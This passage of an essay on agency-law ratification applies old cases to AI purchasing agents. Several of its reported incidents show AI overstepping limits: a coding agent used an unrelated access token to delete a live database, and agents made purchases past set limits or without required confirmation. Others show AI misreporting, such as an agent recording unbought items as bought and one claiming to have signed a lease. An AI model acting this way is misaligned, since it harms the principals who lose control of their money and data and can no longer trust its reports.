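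Fry's cutoff makes sense for a supplier that has already said it will not deliver. Suppose the $100,000 contract is for staffing a trade fair on March 15, and the vendor does not show up because it has learned that the purchasing agent had no authority. If the company could approve the contract on March 20, the vendor would be liable for missing an event that was already over. Two of the three judges in the Kidderminster case of 1873 dealt with this danger differently, holding that a principal who ratifies cannot sue for earlier breaches.

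But the cutoff is too strict as a general rule. Principals often ratify after performance has started, as when a buyer pays for goods that have already arrived even though its agent exceeded a spending limit to order them. If an AI agent buys a service that starts immediately, Fry's rule would leave the company no time to ratify.

The Court of Appeal was more flexible in 1890, when it upheld the late confirmation of the copper-mine shares. Portuguese Consolidated Copper Mines had taken twelve weeks to confirm them, from October 24, 1888 to January 16, 1889, whereas two weeks had been too long in the egg case.

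Lord Justice Bowen was the only judge who tried to explain why ratification should have a time limit. He thought that no contract had existed originally, because the two directors who issued the shares had no authority to make one. Ratification was therefore a choice to adopt what they had done, and the company had to make that choice within a reasonable time. If a contract had existed from the start, subject only to proof of the agent's authority, it would not have mattered when the proof arrived. What counted as a reasonable time depended on the facts: "Mere time is nothing except with reference to the circumstances."

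There was no clear repudiation, and the judges considered that both sides had behaved as though the issue was valid. Nothing showed that the company's prospects had changed enough to make a late approval unfair. Bowen also thought it could matter whether other people had gained an interest in the meantime.

A 1912 note in the *Columbia Law Review* objected that the passage of time alone should not release the third party, because someone who believes they have a contract, unlike someone who has made an offer, does not expect their consent to lapse if nobody answers. This fairly describes what the third party intends. But a third party that does not know the principal can still refuse is the one that most needs a time limit, because it cannot protect itself by withdrawing or demanding an answer.

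DeMott reports that countries differ widely:

| Law | Time limit for ratifying |
|---|---|
| England, Scotland, South Africa | A reasonable time |
| Netherlands, UNIDROIT, Principles of European Contract Law | The general limitation period for legal claims |
| Belgium | None |

The Belgian rule is less generous to principals than it looks, because a long silence counts as ratification. A Belgian company that waits too long is bound by the contract, whereas an English company can no longer ratify it.

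### Fixed deadlines

Sometimes the parties or a statute set an exact deadline. *Dibbins v Dibbins* (1896) concerned a partnership agreement that let a surviving partner buy a dead partner's share by giving written notice within three months of the death. One partner died, and the survivor was of unsound mind. The survivor's solicitor gave notice within the three months, but without authority. A court later authorized a notice on the survivor's behalf, but this second notice came after the three months had ended.

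Mr. Justice Chitty treated this as an attempt to ratify the solicitor's notice and held that it came too late. He distinguished Lambert's case because nobody there had set a time limit. The result was hard on the survivor, who could not have authorized the solicitor in time and was not speculating on the value of the share. But the rule also has to cover people who are speculating. If a late ratification could validate an unauthorized notice given in time, anyone with a three-month option could have a friend give notice on the last day and then take another month to decide whether to honor it.

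The same reasoning would apply if the vendor's $100,000 offer had been open only until March 15. The purchasing agent's signature on March 3 would not preserve the offer, so the company's approval on March 20 would come too late.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994) applied this rule to a government agency. The commission enforces the law on campaign money, and it had lost a case against the National Rifle Association's political fund in a federal appeals court. It asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but in a case of this kind it needed permission from the Solicitor General, who conducts the government's cases there. The dates were these:

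| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 22, 1993 | The appeals court enters judgment, and a 90-day period for seeking review begins |
| January 18, 1994 | The commission files its petition without permission |
| January 20, 1994 | The 90 days end |
| May 26, 1994 | The Solicitor General approves the petition by letter |
| December 6, 1994 | The Supreme Court dismisses the petition |

The commission filed its petition two days before the deadline, but the Solicitor General approved it 126 days too late. The Court reasoned that because he could not have filed a petition himself on May 26, he could not ratify the commission's that day. Otherwise, he could extend a deadline that only Congress had the power to change. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the commission had never needed permission.

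Courts disagree more about ordinary lawsuits. The Supreme Court cited a Wisconsin decision barring a town from ratifying a lawsuit after the limitation period ended, and a New Jersey decision allowing a city to do so. English courts have followed the more lenient approach. The best argument for it is that limitation periods exist mainly to ensure that defendants are warned in time, and a defendant who receives a lawsuit before the deadline has had that warning. The argument has little force when a deadline limits a court's power to hear a case, as the 90-day limit does.

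The same problem arose in the prosecution of James Comey, a former FBI director, which the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) describes. Lindsey Halligan, an interim U.S. attorney, presented the case to the grand jury alone. The limitation period for the charges ended on September 30, 2025. On October 31, after Comey had challenged Halligan's appointment, the Attorney General ratified what she had done. A federal judge dismissed the indictment on November 24, mainly because the appointment was invalid, and rejected the ratification.

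The judge rejected the ratification partly because of timing. The government argued that the Attorney General could still have obtained an indictment on October 31, because a statute allows six months to seek a new indictment after a court dismisses an old one. The judge answered that no court had dismissed the first indictment by that date. Pacific Legal Foundation's *US v. Comey PLF Amicus Brief* (2026) likewise argues that a common-law "timing rule" forbids the ratification.

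An appeals court heard the case in September 2026. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the prosecution. The court could therefore decide the appeal on the appointment and leave the question of timing open.

### When circumstances change

Under § 4.05(2) of the Restatement, a principal cannot ratify after a material change in circumstances that would make it unfair to bind the third party, unless the third party chooses to be bound. Suppose an agent sells a warehouse without authority on March 1, it burns down on March 4, and the owner approves the sale on March 6. If the approval took effect as of March 1, the buyer could have to pay for a destroyed building. Section 4.05(2) releases the buyer, who may still go through with the purchase if the land alone is worth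 the price. An ordinary rise or fall in the market probably does not count as a material change, since third parties would then hardly need their separate right to withdraw.

Late ratification is most clearly unfair in insurance, because the principal may already know whether the insurer will have to pay. In *Grover v Matthews* (1910), Mr. Justice Hamilton held that a principal cannot ratify a fire insurance contract after learning of the fire.

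Suppose a policy on a $200,000 house costs $1,000 a year, and one house in 250 burns down each year. If agents buy 250 such policies with authority, the insurer collects $250,000 and pays out $200,000. If the agents lack authority and the owners can wait to decide whether to ratify, the 249 owners whose houses are still standing decline to pay. The owner of the burned house ratifies, pays $1,000 and claims $200,000, so the insurer has taken on the same risk for $1,000 instead of $250,000.

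Under the opposite rule in English marine insurance, a cargo owner can ratify a policy even after learning that the ship has sunk. Hamilton refused to extend this rule to fire insurance. The marine rule suited merchants who insured goods for owners overseas, when a letter could take months to arrive. It also does the insurer little harm if the agent pays the premium at the start and the insurer keeps it whether or not the ship arrives. In the example, the insurer would then collect its $250,000 as planned, and refusing to pay for the one loss would give it a windfall.

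Instead of distinguishing fires from shipwrecks, it would be better to ask whether the insurer was certain to keep the premium if nothing went wrong. If so, the insurer was paid for the risk and should cover the loss. If the owner could have refused to pay, or could have demanded the premium back, Hamilton's rule is right for ships as well as houses.

### Rights gained in the meantime

The limits so far protect the third party, or someone else who relies on a deadline, but outsiders also have a separate protection. Under § 4.02(2)(c) of the Restatement, ratification cannot diminish rights or interests in the subject matter that people outside the transaction acquired before the ratification. Section 2313 of the California Civil Code is broader because it bars making an unauthorized act valid retroactively if that would prejudice third persons who have not consented, whether or not they have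 any right in the property.

A creditor's lien, a claim against particular property as security for a debt, is a typical example. Suppose a manager sells one of the company's trucks without authority on June 1. On June 4 a creditor suing the company gets a court to attach the truck as security for the claim. The company ratifies the sale on June 8. If relation back applied without limit, the truck would have belonged to the buyer since June 1, and the creditor would have attached someone else's property. Page explains that a corporation cannot defeat an attachment in this way. The buyer gets the truck subject to the creditor's claim.

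Outsiders may also have interests that are not property rights. In an English election dispute of 1901, a candidate had a contract with the council, and a committee had released him from it without authority. The council ratified the release only after nomination day. Mr. Justice Channell refused to treat the candidate as released on nomination day, because doing so would affect the voters and the other candidates. They had no right in the contract, so § 4.02(2)(c) would probably not have helped them, but § 2313 might have.

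*Bird v Brown* (1850) is the leading English case on intervening rights. An unpaid seller can stop goods that are on their way to an insolvent buyer. Someone did this in the seller's name without authority. The people administering the bankrupt buyer's estate then demanded the goods from the ship, which ended the transit, and the seller ratified the stop only afterward. The court held that the ratification came too late for the seller to take the goods back, because the estate was already entitled to them.

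Lawyers have drawn two rules from this kind of case. The narrower one protects anyone who gained a right in the goods before the ratification. Under the wider one, a principal can ratify only an act that it could still do itself on the day it ratifies. The U.S. Supreme Court stated both together in 1874, when it said that "the intervening rights of third persons cannot be defeated by the ratification". In 1994 it used the wider rule to dismiss the election commission's petition.

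Legal scholar Tan Cheng-Han argued in a 2001 article that courts have applied the principle from *Bird v Brown* to cases where it did not belong, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 Further reading*.

That view has some support, because the wider rule is hard to reconcile with other English decisions. After Lambert withdrew his offer, the company's board could no longer have accepted it, yet the court let the board ratify an earlier acceptance. In *Dibbins*, Chitty also relied on *Bird v Brown*, although the dead partner's estate was the other party to the bargain, not an outsider. He reached a sensible result, but the three-month limit in the agreement was enough to justify it.

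American courts apply the wider rule more consistently, since they let the third party withdraw. Still, it would be clearer to separate deadlines from the rule about outsiders. Deadlines protect people who need to know by a certain date where they stand, while the rule about outsiders protects what outsiders have already gained, even if the principal ratified as quickly as it could.

### Two buyers for one machine

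Suppose an agent without authority sells the owner's machine to one buyer for $40,000 on March 1. On March 5 the owner, unaware of this, sells the machine to a second buyer for $38,000. The owner then learns of the better price and ratifies the first sale on March 9.

Under Section 4.02(2)(c), the second buyer keeps the machine because he or she acquired it on March 5, four days before the ratification. If relation back had no exceptions, and ownership passed as soon as a sale was agreed, the machine would have belonged to the first buyer since March 1. The owner would have had nothing to sell on March 5 and could collect the extra $2,000 at the second buyer's expense.

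The first buyer has a claim for money. Section 4.02(2)(c) protects only outsiders, so the ratification should still bind the owner to the first buyer, even though the owner cannot deliver the machine. If a similar machine now costs $43,000, the first buyer can claim $3,000, plus the return of anything already paid.

A court that insisted on the wider rule might instead hold that the owner could not ratify the sale of a machine it no longer had. The first buyer would then have to claim the $3,000 from the agent, and would get nothing if the agent was software that nobody was liable for. The first buyer would probably be in the same position if the owner had known about the first sale on March 5, because selling the machine to someone else looks like a refusal to ratify the first sale.

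The first buyer is in a much stronger position if the agent had apparent authority. The first sale would then have bound the owner from March 1 without any ratification, so the second buyer could not rely on § 4.02(2)(c). The ordinary rules for an owner who sells the same thing twice would decide between the buyers.

UNIDROIT uses almost the same double sale as an example and leaves the answer to the applicable law. Its agency rules cover only the relations between the principal or the agent and the third party, so they don't settle a dispute between two buyers. Leaving the question to national law is also practical, because countries differ on when a buyer becomes the owner. In England, ownership of a particular machine can pass when the parties agree on the sale. In Germany, it normally passes on delivery.

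If the machine were in Germany and still in the owner's warehouse on March 9, neither buyer would own it. The owner would have promised one machine to two people, and backdating the first promise would not settle who gets it. Whoever took delivery would normally become the owner, and the other would claim damages.

DeMott notes that under Dutch law any interested party, not just the third party, can set the principal a deadline for ratification. A second buyer who hears about the first sale can therefore set one.

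### AI agents that make linked deals

A human agent who exceeds their authority usually makes one deal that someone notices before much else has happened. If a company uses several AI agents, they may make many deals over the same property between a manager's checks.

Suppose an equipment rental company's sales software sells an excavator at 9:00 a.m. for $90,000, which is above the software's limit. At 9:20 the company's booking software, which still lists the excavator as available, rents it to a builder for June. At 11:00 its finance software adds the excavator to the collateral for the company's bank loan. Both later deals are within each program's limits, so they bind the company. At 4:00 p.m. a manager who likes the price approves the sale.

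The approval dates the sale back to 9:00, but the builder and the bank keep their rights. The company has promised the buyer an excavator free of other claims, but the builder will be using it in June and the bank can seize it if the loan goes unpaid. To perform the contract, the company must buy out the builder and persuade the bank to release the excavator, or pay the buyer damages. An approval at 9:10 would have avoided these problems if it had also updated the records.

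Ratification helps some outsiders. If the buyer resold the excavator at noon, the new buyer's claim depends on the 9:00 sale and becomes stronger when the company ratifies it. DeMott notes that ratification can reassure such "fourth parties". The difficulty comes from outsiders whose rights conflict with the unauthorized deal, and in this example the company's own software gave both of them those rights.

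The order of approval also matters if more than one deal was unauthorized. Suppose the booking software had no power to rent out the excavator either. If the manager approves the sale at 4:00 and the rental at 4:05, the buyer has already acquired the excavator, so the second approval should not reduce the buyer's rights. If the manager approves the rental first, the buyer should take the excavator subject to the rental. A manager who clicks through a list of pending approvals could decide which customer has priority without noticing.

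The risk depends on how long the manager waits and how often the company deals with the same property. If new deals arrive at random, at an average of *r* per day, the chance that at least one arrives during a wait of *t* days is 1 − e^(−rt). With invented rates, the chances are roughly:

| New deals over the same property | Wait of one hour | Wait of one day | Wait of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
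| One every 50 days | 0.1% | 2% | 13% |
| One a day | 4% | 63% | 99.9% |
| One an hour | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The first row might describe a factory machine, and the last row advertising space or computing capacity. The table overstates the danger, because some of the new deals would not conflict with the unauthorized one. But a manager who reviews unusual deals once a week can expect few problems with factory machines and constant ones with advertising space.

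Fast trading should also shorten the reasonable time for ratifying. Under Bowen's test, an hour could be too long for computing capacity that buyers resell every few minutes, while three weeks might be acceptable for an excavator.

The company can reduce the risk by having its records mark property as unavailable as soon as any AI agent agrees to dispose of it, even if the agreement exceeds the agent's limit. The mark should stay until a manager approves or refuses the deal. Before approving, the manager should list every deal over the same property since the unauthorized one, which the timestamps in the company's logs should make easy. If an outsider's right conflicts with the deal, the manager can ask that person to give it up in writing, and should get the answer before confirming anything to the buyer.

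## When an accomplished act leaves the principal little choice

A principal can know all the facts, act in time and meet every other condition for ratification, and still have no good option. Suppose the $100,000 service contract is worth only $80,000 to the company. The manager would have refused if the purchasing agent had asked before signing. But the agent signed on March 3, and the manager finds the contract on March 20. By then the vendor has done its set-up work and moved the company's data onto its own system.

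If apparent authority does not bind the company, the company owes the vendor no damages for refusing the contract, but refusing still costs money. Suppose the company would pay $15,000 to settle the vendor's claim for the set-up work, $14,000 to move the data back, and $6,000 for lawyers and staff time. The unwinding cost, which is the cost to the principal of refusing or reversing an act already done, is then $35,000. Ratifying loses only $20,000, so a sensible manager ratifies a contract that the company would never have agreed to beforehand. The contract is a fait accompli, an accomplished act that the principal accepts because undoing it would cost more.

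Let *v* be what an act is worth to the principal, *p* its price and *u* the cost of unwinding it. A principal who decides beforehand approves the act if *v* − *p* is more than zero. One who decides afterwards ratifies it if *v* − *p* is more than −*u*. Ratification therefore lets through every act that prior approval would, plus every losing act whose loss is smaller than the unwinding cost. Rasmusen (2004) writes in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* that a principal who ratifies "sees no mistake worth the cost of renegotiation".

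The unwinding cost usually grows while the principal is unaware of the act. Suppose it was $1,000 on the day the agent signed and rose by $2,000 a day:

| Date the manager finds the contract | Cost of refusing | Cost of ratifying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | $1,000 | $20,000 | Refuse |
| March 12 | $19,000 | $20,000 | Refuse |
| March 13 | $21,000 | $20,000 | Ratify |
| March 20 | $35,000 | $20,000 | Ratify |

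The contract was equally bad on all four dates. From March 13 it was simply too expensive to refuse.

### Why a high ratification rate proves little

A company might judge an agent by how often it ratifies the agent's unauthorized acts. Suppose an agent signs ten contracts above its limit. Three would gain the company $30,000, $10,000 and $5,000. The other seven would cost it $5,000, $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The table compares three ways of handling the contracts, assuming that asking first is free and no offer expires while the agent waits.

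| | Agent asks first | Agent acts first, unwinding costs $2,000 | Agent acts first, unwinding costs $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts the company accepts | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Company's total gain or loss | +$45,000 | +$31,000 | −$105,000 |

The agent chose the same contracts each time. In the last column, the company ratifies 80% of them because getting out of a contract is so expensive, so the high rate is not evidence that the agent chose well.

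The problem would be worse if a developer trained an AI agent to increase the share of its purchases that customers keep. That training would reward good purchases, but it would also reward nonrefundable deposits and immediate start dates, even if nobody intended it to.

A better measure is to ask the manager which of the ratified contracts he or she would have approved beforehand. Hindsight will distort some of the answers, and a manager may not like admitting that the company is stuck with a contract. But an honest manager would score this agent at three out of ten.

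### Keeping the claim against the agent

Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to act within its authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who exceeds its authority breaches this duty even if it made an honest mistake about the limit, as DeMott points out.

Ratification normally waives the claim for that breach and restores the agent's right to commission. That would be unfair to a company that ratified only to lose $20,000 instead of $35,000. Under Section 4.02(2)(b), therefore, a ratification does not help the agent against the principal if the principal ratified to avoid a loss. The company has a contract with the vendor and can still claim its $20,000 loss from the purchasing agent.

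The Restatement illustrates the exception with a principal who files a claim in a borrower's bankruptcy to recover money that the agent lent without authority. The example comes from the California Supreme Court's *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1907). The directors of a pickle company had allowed its president, Smith, to extend about $15,000 of credit to a customer. When the customer couldn't pay its promissory notes, Smith gave it company checks to pay them off and took new notes. He also charged the customer a commission. When the customer failed, the directors discovered about $60,000 of its notes. The company recovered part of the debt in bankruptcy and sued Smith's estate for the rest.

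The court rejected the estate's argument that the company had ratified Smith's dealings by collecting on the notes. It gave the example of an agent told to sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel who sells it for fifty cents to a buyer entitled to trust his authority. The principal cannot cancel the sale, and accepting the fifty cents does not excuse the agent from paying the other fifty.

According to the court, ratification releases the agent only if the principal could still have rescinded the deal after learning all the facts. This test is awkward for the company with the $100,000 contract because, unlike the wheat seller, it can refuse, but only at a high price.

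The agent could rely on the California Supreme Court's decision in *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972). Joyce Rakestraw's husband forged her name on a $75,000 note, secured on her land, to finance a supermarket. She found out within days of endorsing the loan check and consulted a lawyer, but did nothing about the forgery for three years, while claiming to own the business and demanding shares in it. After the business and the marriage had failed, she won $30,000 from Rodrigues, a friend of her husband who had helped get the forged document notarized. The court reversed the award because she had ratified the forgeries. She objected that the borrowed money was already gone when she found out, but the court answered that she could still have escaped liability by telling the lenders about the forgery.

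In the court's view, Rakestraw could have refused without losing anything, and she kept quiet because she hoped to profit. The company, however, loses $35,000 by refusing. The 1907 court thought it fair to release the agent when the principal could have rescinded and "nobody would be injured", which isn't true here. Section 4.02(2)(b) also depends on why the principal ratified, and the company did so to avoid a larger loss. But if a manager writes that the service looks useful after all, the agent could argue that the company ratified for that reason.

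In *Fenner v. Dobie* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1932), Dobie's brokers had bought 200 bales of cotton in his name, and the trial court found that he had not authorized the purchase. He told the brokers' employee this on the day of the purchase and objected twice more over the next five days. The brokers' manager then told him that a government report was due within minutes and that he would need to put up more money to keep the cotton. They agreed that Dobie should sell it and that they would settle their differences later. The sale lost more than $500. The appeals court held that, as between Dobie and the brokers, ordering the sale did not ratify the purchase.

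Dobie won because he had objected from the start and both sides understood that the sale did not settle their dispute. A company in his position should tell the agent in writing: "We are approving this contract only because cancelling it would cost us more. We do not give up our claim against you for the loss." DeMott reports that French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving its rights against the agent, so the same letter should work there. In English law, a principal can ratify for one purpose but not another.

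The principal's claim against the agent may still be worth little. Rasmusen assumes that the principal ordinarily cannot recover such a loss from the agent, who may be too poor, or may have fled or hidden their assets. An employer can at least dismiss an employee who ignores a spending limit.

### Ratifying because of a false report

Under § 4.02(2)(a), ratification does not benefit a person who brought it about by misrepresentation or other conduct that would make a contract voidable. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the manager that canceling would cost $35,000, when it would cost $5,000. The company ratifies and loses $20,000 instead of $5,000. The agent cannot use the ratification as a defense. If the vendor gave the false figure, the vendor cannot enforce the ratification. If the vendor is innocent, the company would need a different argument, such as that it did not know a material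 fact.

Concealment can have the same result. In an earlier appeal about the pickle company, *Pacific Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1904), Smith was trying to collect on notes he held. At every meeting, the directors had asked whether the customer was paying its notes on time, and the company's secretary had always said yes while Smith sat silent. The court held that he could not claim the company had ratified his dealings and so "reap the fruits of his own concealment".

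In the later appeal, Smith's estate argued that the directors could have found the truth in the company's books. The court accepted that directors normally count as knowing what the books show, but only to protect third parties and stockholders. It would not let a dishonest officer use that rule against the company. By analogy, an AI provider should not be able to excuse a misleading summary by pointing to an accurate log. The rule supports a vendor's argument that the company knew what was in its logs, because a vendor is a third party, although the judges had in mind ledgers that a director could read in an afternoon.

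An AI agent can give a false report without anyone deciding to lie. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists gave orders to Vendo, a purchasing agent built by the startup Andon Labs. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

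Section 4.02(2)(a) can apply even if no one lied, since American contract law also lets people escape contracts over innocent misrepresentations that are material. The company's main difficulty is showing whose misrepresentation it was. If a court attributes the software's report to the provider, the provider cannot rely on the ratification, but it may be able to if the court treats the software as the company's own tool, because the company would then have misled itself.

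### Whom the company can sue when the agent is software

A claim against the agent is useless if the agent cannot be sued. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* points out that an AI agent is not a separate legal person who can share the liability. The claim that § 4.02(2)(b) preserves would then have no defendant. Because the software owes no duties, the company also has no claim under § 8.09 unless someone else owed the duty.

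The people behind the software cannot escape responsibility by blaming it either. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper's argument that a system's autonomy should not by itself mean that no one is responsible. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. But the company and its provider can still argue about which of them should bear the $20,000 loss.

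The company would do best if the court treated the provider as the company's agent, as Stern and Greenwood think a court might. The provider would then owe the duty in § 8.09, and ratifying to avoid a loss would not release the provider from it. If the provider is only a software seller, ratification should not release it either, because the company's claim is for a defective product or a broken promise. The provider might reply that the company chose to accept the loss, but the company can answer that it chose the smaller of two losses, as the pickle company did by collecting what it could.

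The provider may have influenced the act as well as supplied the tool. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have extensive but hidden and incomplete influence over what an AI agent does for its user. She argues that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with them, but she would adapt it rather than abandon it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, count platforms and advertisers among the shadow principals. *AI Agents are not ready*, a position paper, distinguishes the roles of the firms that train the model, host it and build the application.

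Suppose the provider earns a fee on each completed purchase and designs the software to finish a task instead of stopping to request approval. The provider then profits from unauthorized purchases that the company pays for. If the provider is not legally the company's agent, it may owe no duty of loyalty that forbids this.

Rasmusen would generally put the loss from a mistaken contract on whoever could have avoided the mistake most easily. If the company set no spending limit, it should probably bear the loss. If it set a $50,000 limit in the provider's settings and the software ignored it, the provider should pay. The case is harder if the company wrote the limit only as an ordinary sentence in its instructions, because each side could have made the limit more reliable.

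The contract between them may override any such division. Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over a period such as a year. If the company pays $1,000 a month under a one-year cap, it can recover at most $12,000 of its $20,000. There seems to be no good public survey of how far AI providers accept liability for contracts that exceed a customer's limits. A company should therefore read its own contract before letting an AI agent sign anything, and try to add three terms:

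- The provider covers losses from any act above a limit that the customer has set in the software.
- Unwinding costs count as direct losses.
- Approving an act to reduce a loss does not release the provider.

Large customers may get these terms, but an individual shopper will not. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes consumers' legal protections as murky when an AI agent makes a mistake with their money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information presented to each participant in a purchase, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records don't help when an AI agent buys something the user didn't approve. Even if the user can prove what happened, there may be nobody to recover the money from.

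### How approved exceptions become authority

Ratifying one unauthorized act can make it harder to refuse the next. Suppose the purchasing agent had already signed contracts for $60,000, $75,000 and $90,000 despite the $50,000 limit, and the company approved each one without comment. The agent could reasonably conclude that the company no longer cares about the limit. DeMott quotes the Restatement's comment on § 2.02, under which the principal's acquiescence in similar past acts is relevant to whether the agent reasonably believed it had authority.

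The vendor may reach the same conclusion. Under the comment on § 3.03, a principal's inaction creates apparent authority if it gives a third party reason to believe that the principal is deliberately going along with the agent's acts. The Supreme Court of California called a bank's passivity "tantamount to assent" to its agent's acts because the bank had known of certain payments for more than a year before questioning them.

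If the agent has gained actual authority, the $100,000 contract binds the company, which has no claim against the agent because the agent has not breached its duty. This can happen even if the vendor knows nothing about the earlier contracts. If only the agent's apparent authority has grown, the company is still bound to a vendor who knew of the earlier approvals, but it keeps its claim against the agent.

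In either case, refusing the contract is now a breach. If the vendor can also claim $25,000 in lost profit, the cost of unwinding the contract rises from $35,000 to $60,000. The company will then accept even worse contracts, which extends the agent's authority further.

A manager should count this cost before ratifying. Suppose approving the $100,000 contract without comment could lead to another contract with the same $20,000 loss. If the second loss is certain, ratifying costs $40,000 in total, and the company should refuse, which costs $35,000. If the chance is 50%, ratifying costs $30,000 on average and is still cheaper than refusing.

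Ratifying the contract and preventing a repeat would be far cheaper. The manager should tell the agent that the approval covers this contract only, since actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. The manager should also tell the vendor, "This approval covers only this contract. Our purchasing agent's limit is still $50,000." If the company then accepts a fifth contract without comment, these messages will have little effect.

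It is unclear how a court would decide what an AI agent reasonably believed. The court could ask what a sensible employee would have concluded from the same instructions and history of approvals. Twenty quick clicks on "approve" would then be evidence that the limit had risen, even if the manager saw each one as a favor.

Telling the software that an approval was a one-time exception may not be enough either. Luna, an AI agent that runs a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look up the policy. A company that wants to keep a $50,000 limit should therefore build it into whatever system releases the money.

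### Cases involving AI agents

OpenAI released Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, on January 23, 2025 (Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). About two weeks later, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose article Desai and Riedl cite, reported that Operator had bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery. Operator didn't ask him to confirm the purchase, although OpenAI had designed it to seek confirmation before buying.

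This was one journalist's test of a new product, so it shows that the safeguard could fail but not how often. The amount at stake was also small. Still, a buyer might accept the purchase because disputing it would take time. If the eggs were worth $10 to the buyer, the loss would be about $21, and many people would rather lose that than spend an hour arguing with a delivery company.

Luna made larger commitments. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a corporate card and a lease on a shop, and told it to make a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna signed up for trash collection, a security system and internet service. It also scheduled a router delivery for early one Sunday morning without checking whether its human contact would be available.

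Luna should have asked, because someone had to be there to receive the router. But the lab had told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space, so Luna probably had authority to arrange the delivery, and the lab had nothing to ratify. The same is true of the 1,000 toilet seat covers that Luna ordered for the staff bathroom, 999 of which ended up on the shop floor. Kolt raises this problem with a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million, without making clear when the agent has to come back for consent. A user who gives a broader instruction can later call fewer of the agent's acts unauthorized.

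Andon Labs also kept the most expensive commitments for itself. The lab signed the three-year lease, though Luna claimed to have signed it. The lab also formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing the employee who was always late, people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

An earlier agent called Claudius, which Andon Labs and Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, may have exceeded its limit of $80 per order. Reporters talked it into approving a PlayStation 5, which costs several times as much. The account doesn't explain how the order got past the limit. The machine gave the console away, so there was little left to undo, and the experiment ended more than $1,000 in debt.

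An incident in April 2026 was much harder to reverse. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. While trying to fix a credential problem in a test environment, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. The company could not choose between ratifying and repudiating, because no third party was trying to enforce a contract. Refusing to approve the deletion would not bring the data back.

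Perhaps the closest case to a fait accompli appears in a 2026 New York Times report that Desai and Riedl cite. A founder used AI tools to run his online business, including its customer service. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honored them. Refusing would have angered customers who had done nothing wrong, and might have led to disputes that cost more than the discounts. Those may not have been his reasons, though, and he may simply have thought it was fair.

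There is little evidence that principals feel forced to ratify what AI agents do. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company keeping a large unauthorized contract because cancelling it would have cost more. Such cases may be rare, or companies may pay without telling anyone. The argument for taking the problem seriously rests mainly on the arithmetic and on cases involving human agents, such as Dobie's brokers.

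### The case for letting agents act first

These risks have to be weighed against the benefits of an act-first rule, under which the agent acts and the principal ratifies or repudiates afterwards. An agent who asks about everything saves the principal very little work. DeMott points out that many agents who exceed their authority are simply mistaken, so it would be wrong to design every rule around rogues. Any delegation also involves some errors. Rasmusen argues that someone who hires a manager to order fruit knows that the manager will sometimes order too much, and in that sense accepts some wrong orders in return for not having to place the orders personally.

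Asking first can also make the company miss an offer that expires. Suppose an AI agent finds one-day offers that would each save the company $3,000 if it wants the service, which it does four times in five. If the agent asks first, the manager answers too late one time in four, so asking costs an average of $600 per offer in missed savings. If the agent acts first and an unwanted contract costs $500 to cancel, the average cost is only $100 per offer, so the company should let the agent act first.

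With these odds, acting first is better as long as an unwanted contract costs less than $3,000 to keep or cancel, whichever is cheaper. Hotel rooms with free cancellation, returnable goods and draft orders fall well below that limit. If the unwanted contracts are like the $100,000 one as it stood on March 20, each costs the company $20,000. Acting first then costs an average of $4,000 per offer, while asking still costs $600.

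The strongest point for the act-first rule is that a manager who reviewed every over-limit contract on the evening the agent signed it could have cancelled even the $100,000 one for $1,000. The rule failed because nobody reviewed the contract for seventeen days. A company that wants its agents to act first needs to know how quickly the cost of cancelling rises, and to review their acts before cancelling a bad contract would cost more than keeping it.

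For extraordinary acts, a daily review may be too late. An agent that borrows $200,000 in the morning can spend it by the afternoon, and the principal must then repay the lender or dispute the debt. A lender that receives an unauthorized guarantee may release funds within the hour, and will resist losing its security. If an agent settles a lawsuit for much less than it is worth, the client may need a new lawyer and a court hearing to reopen the case.

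The agent's honesty doesn't change these costs. It does affect whether the principal should forgive the agent, and perhaps how likely the agent is to repeat the mistake, since a careful employee who has misread a limit once will probably check it next time. An AI agent, however, may repeat the mistake until someone changes the software or its settings. The founder who honored the wrong prices seems to have understood this, because he also kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

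## Choosing between prior approval and later ratification for AI agents

The company cannot change what happened on March 3, but it can decide how its agents should handle the next unusual contract. Besides asking first or seeking ratification later, an agent can make a deal that takes effect only if the company approves, or a binding deal that the company may cancel. These four arrangements differ mainly in who can withdraw while the company decides.

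### Four arrangements

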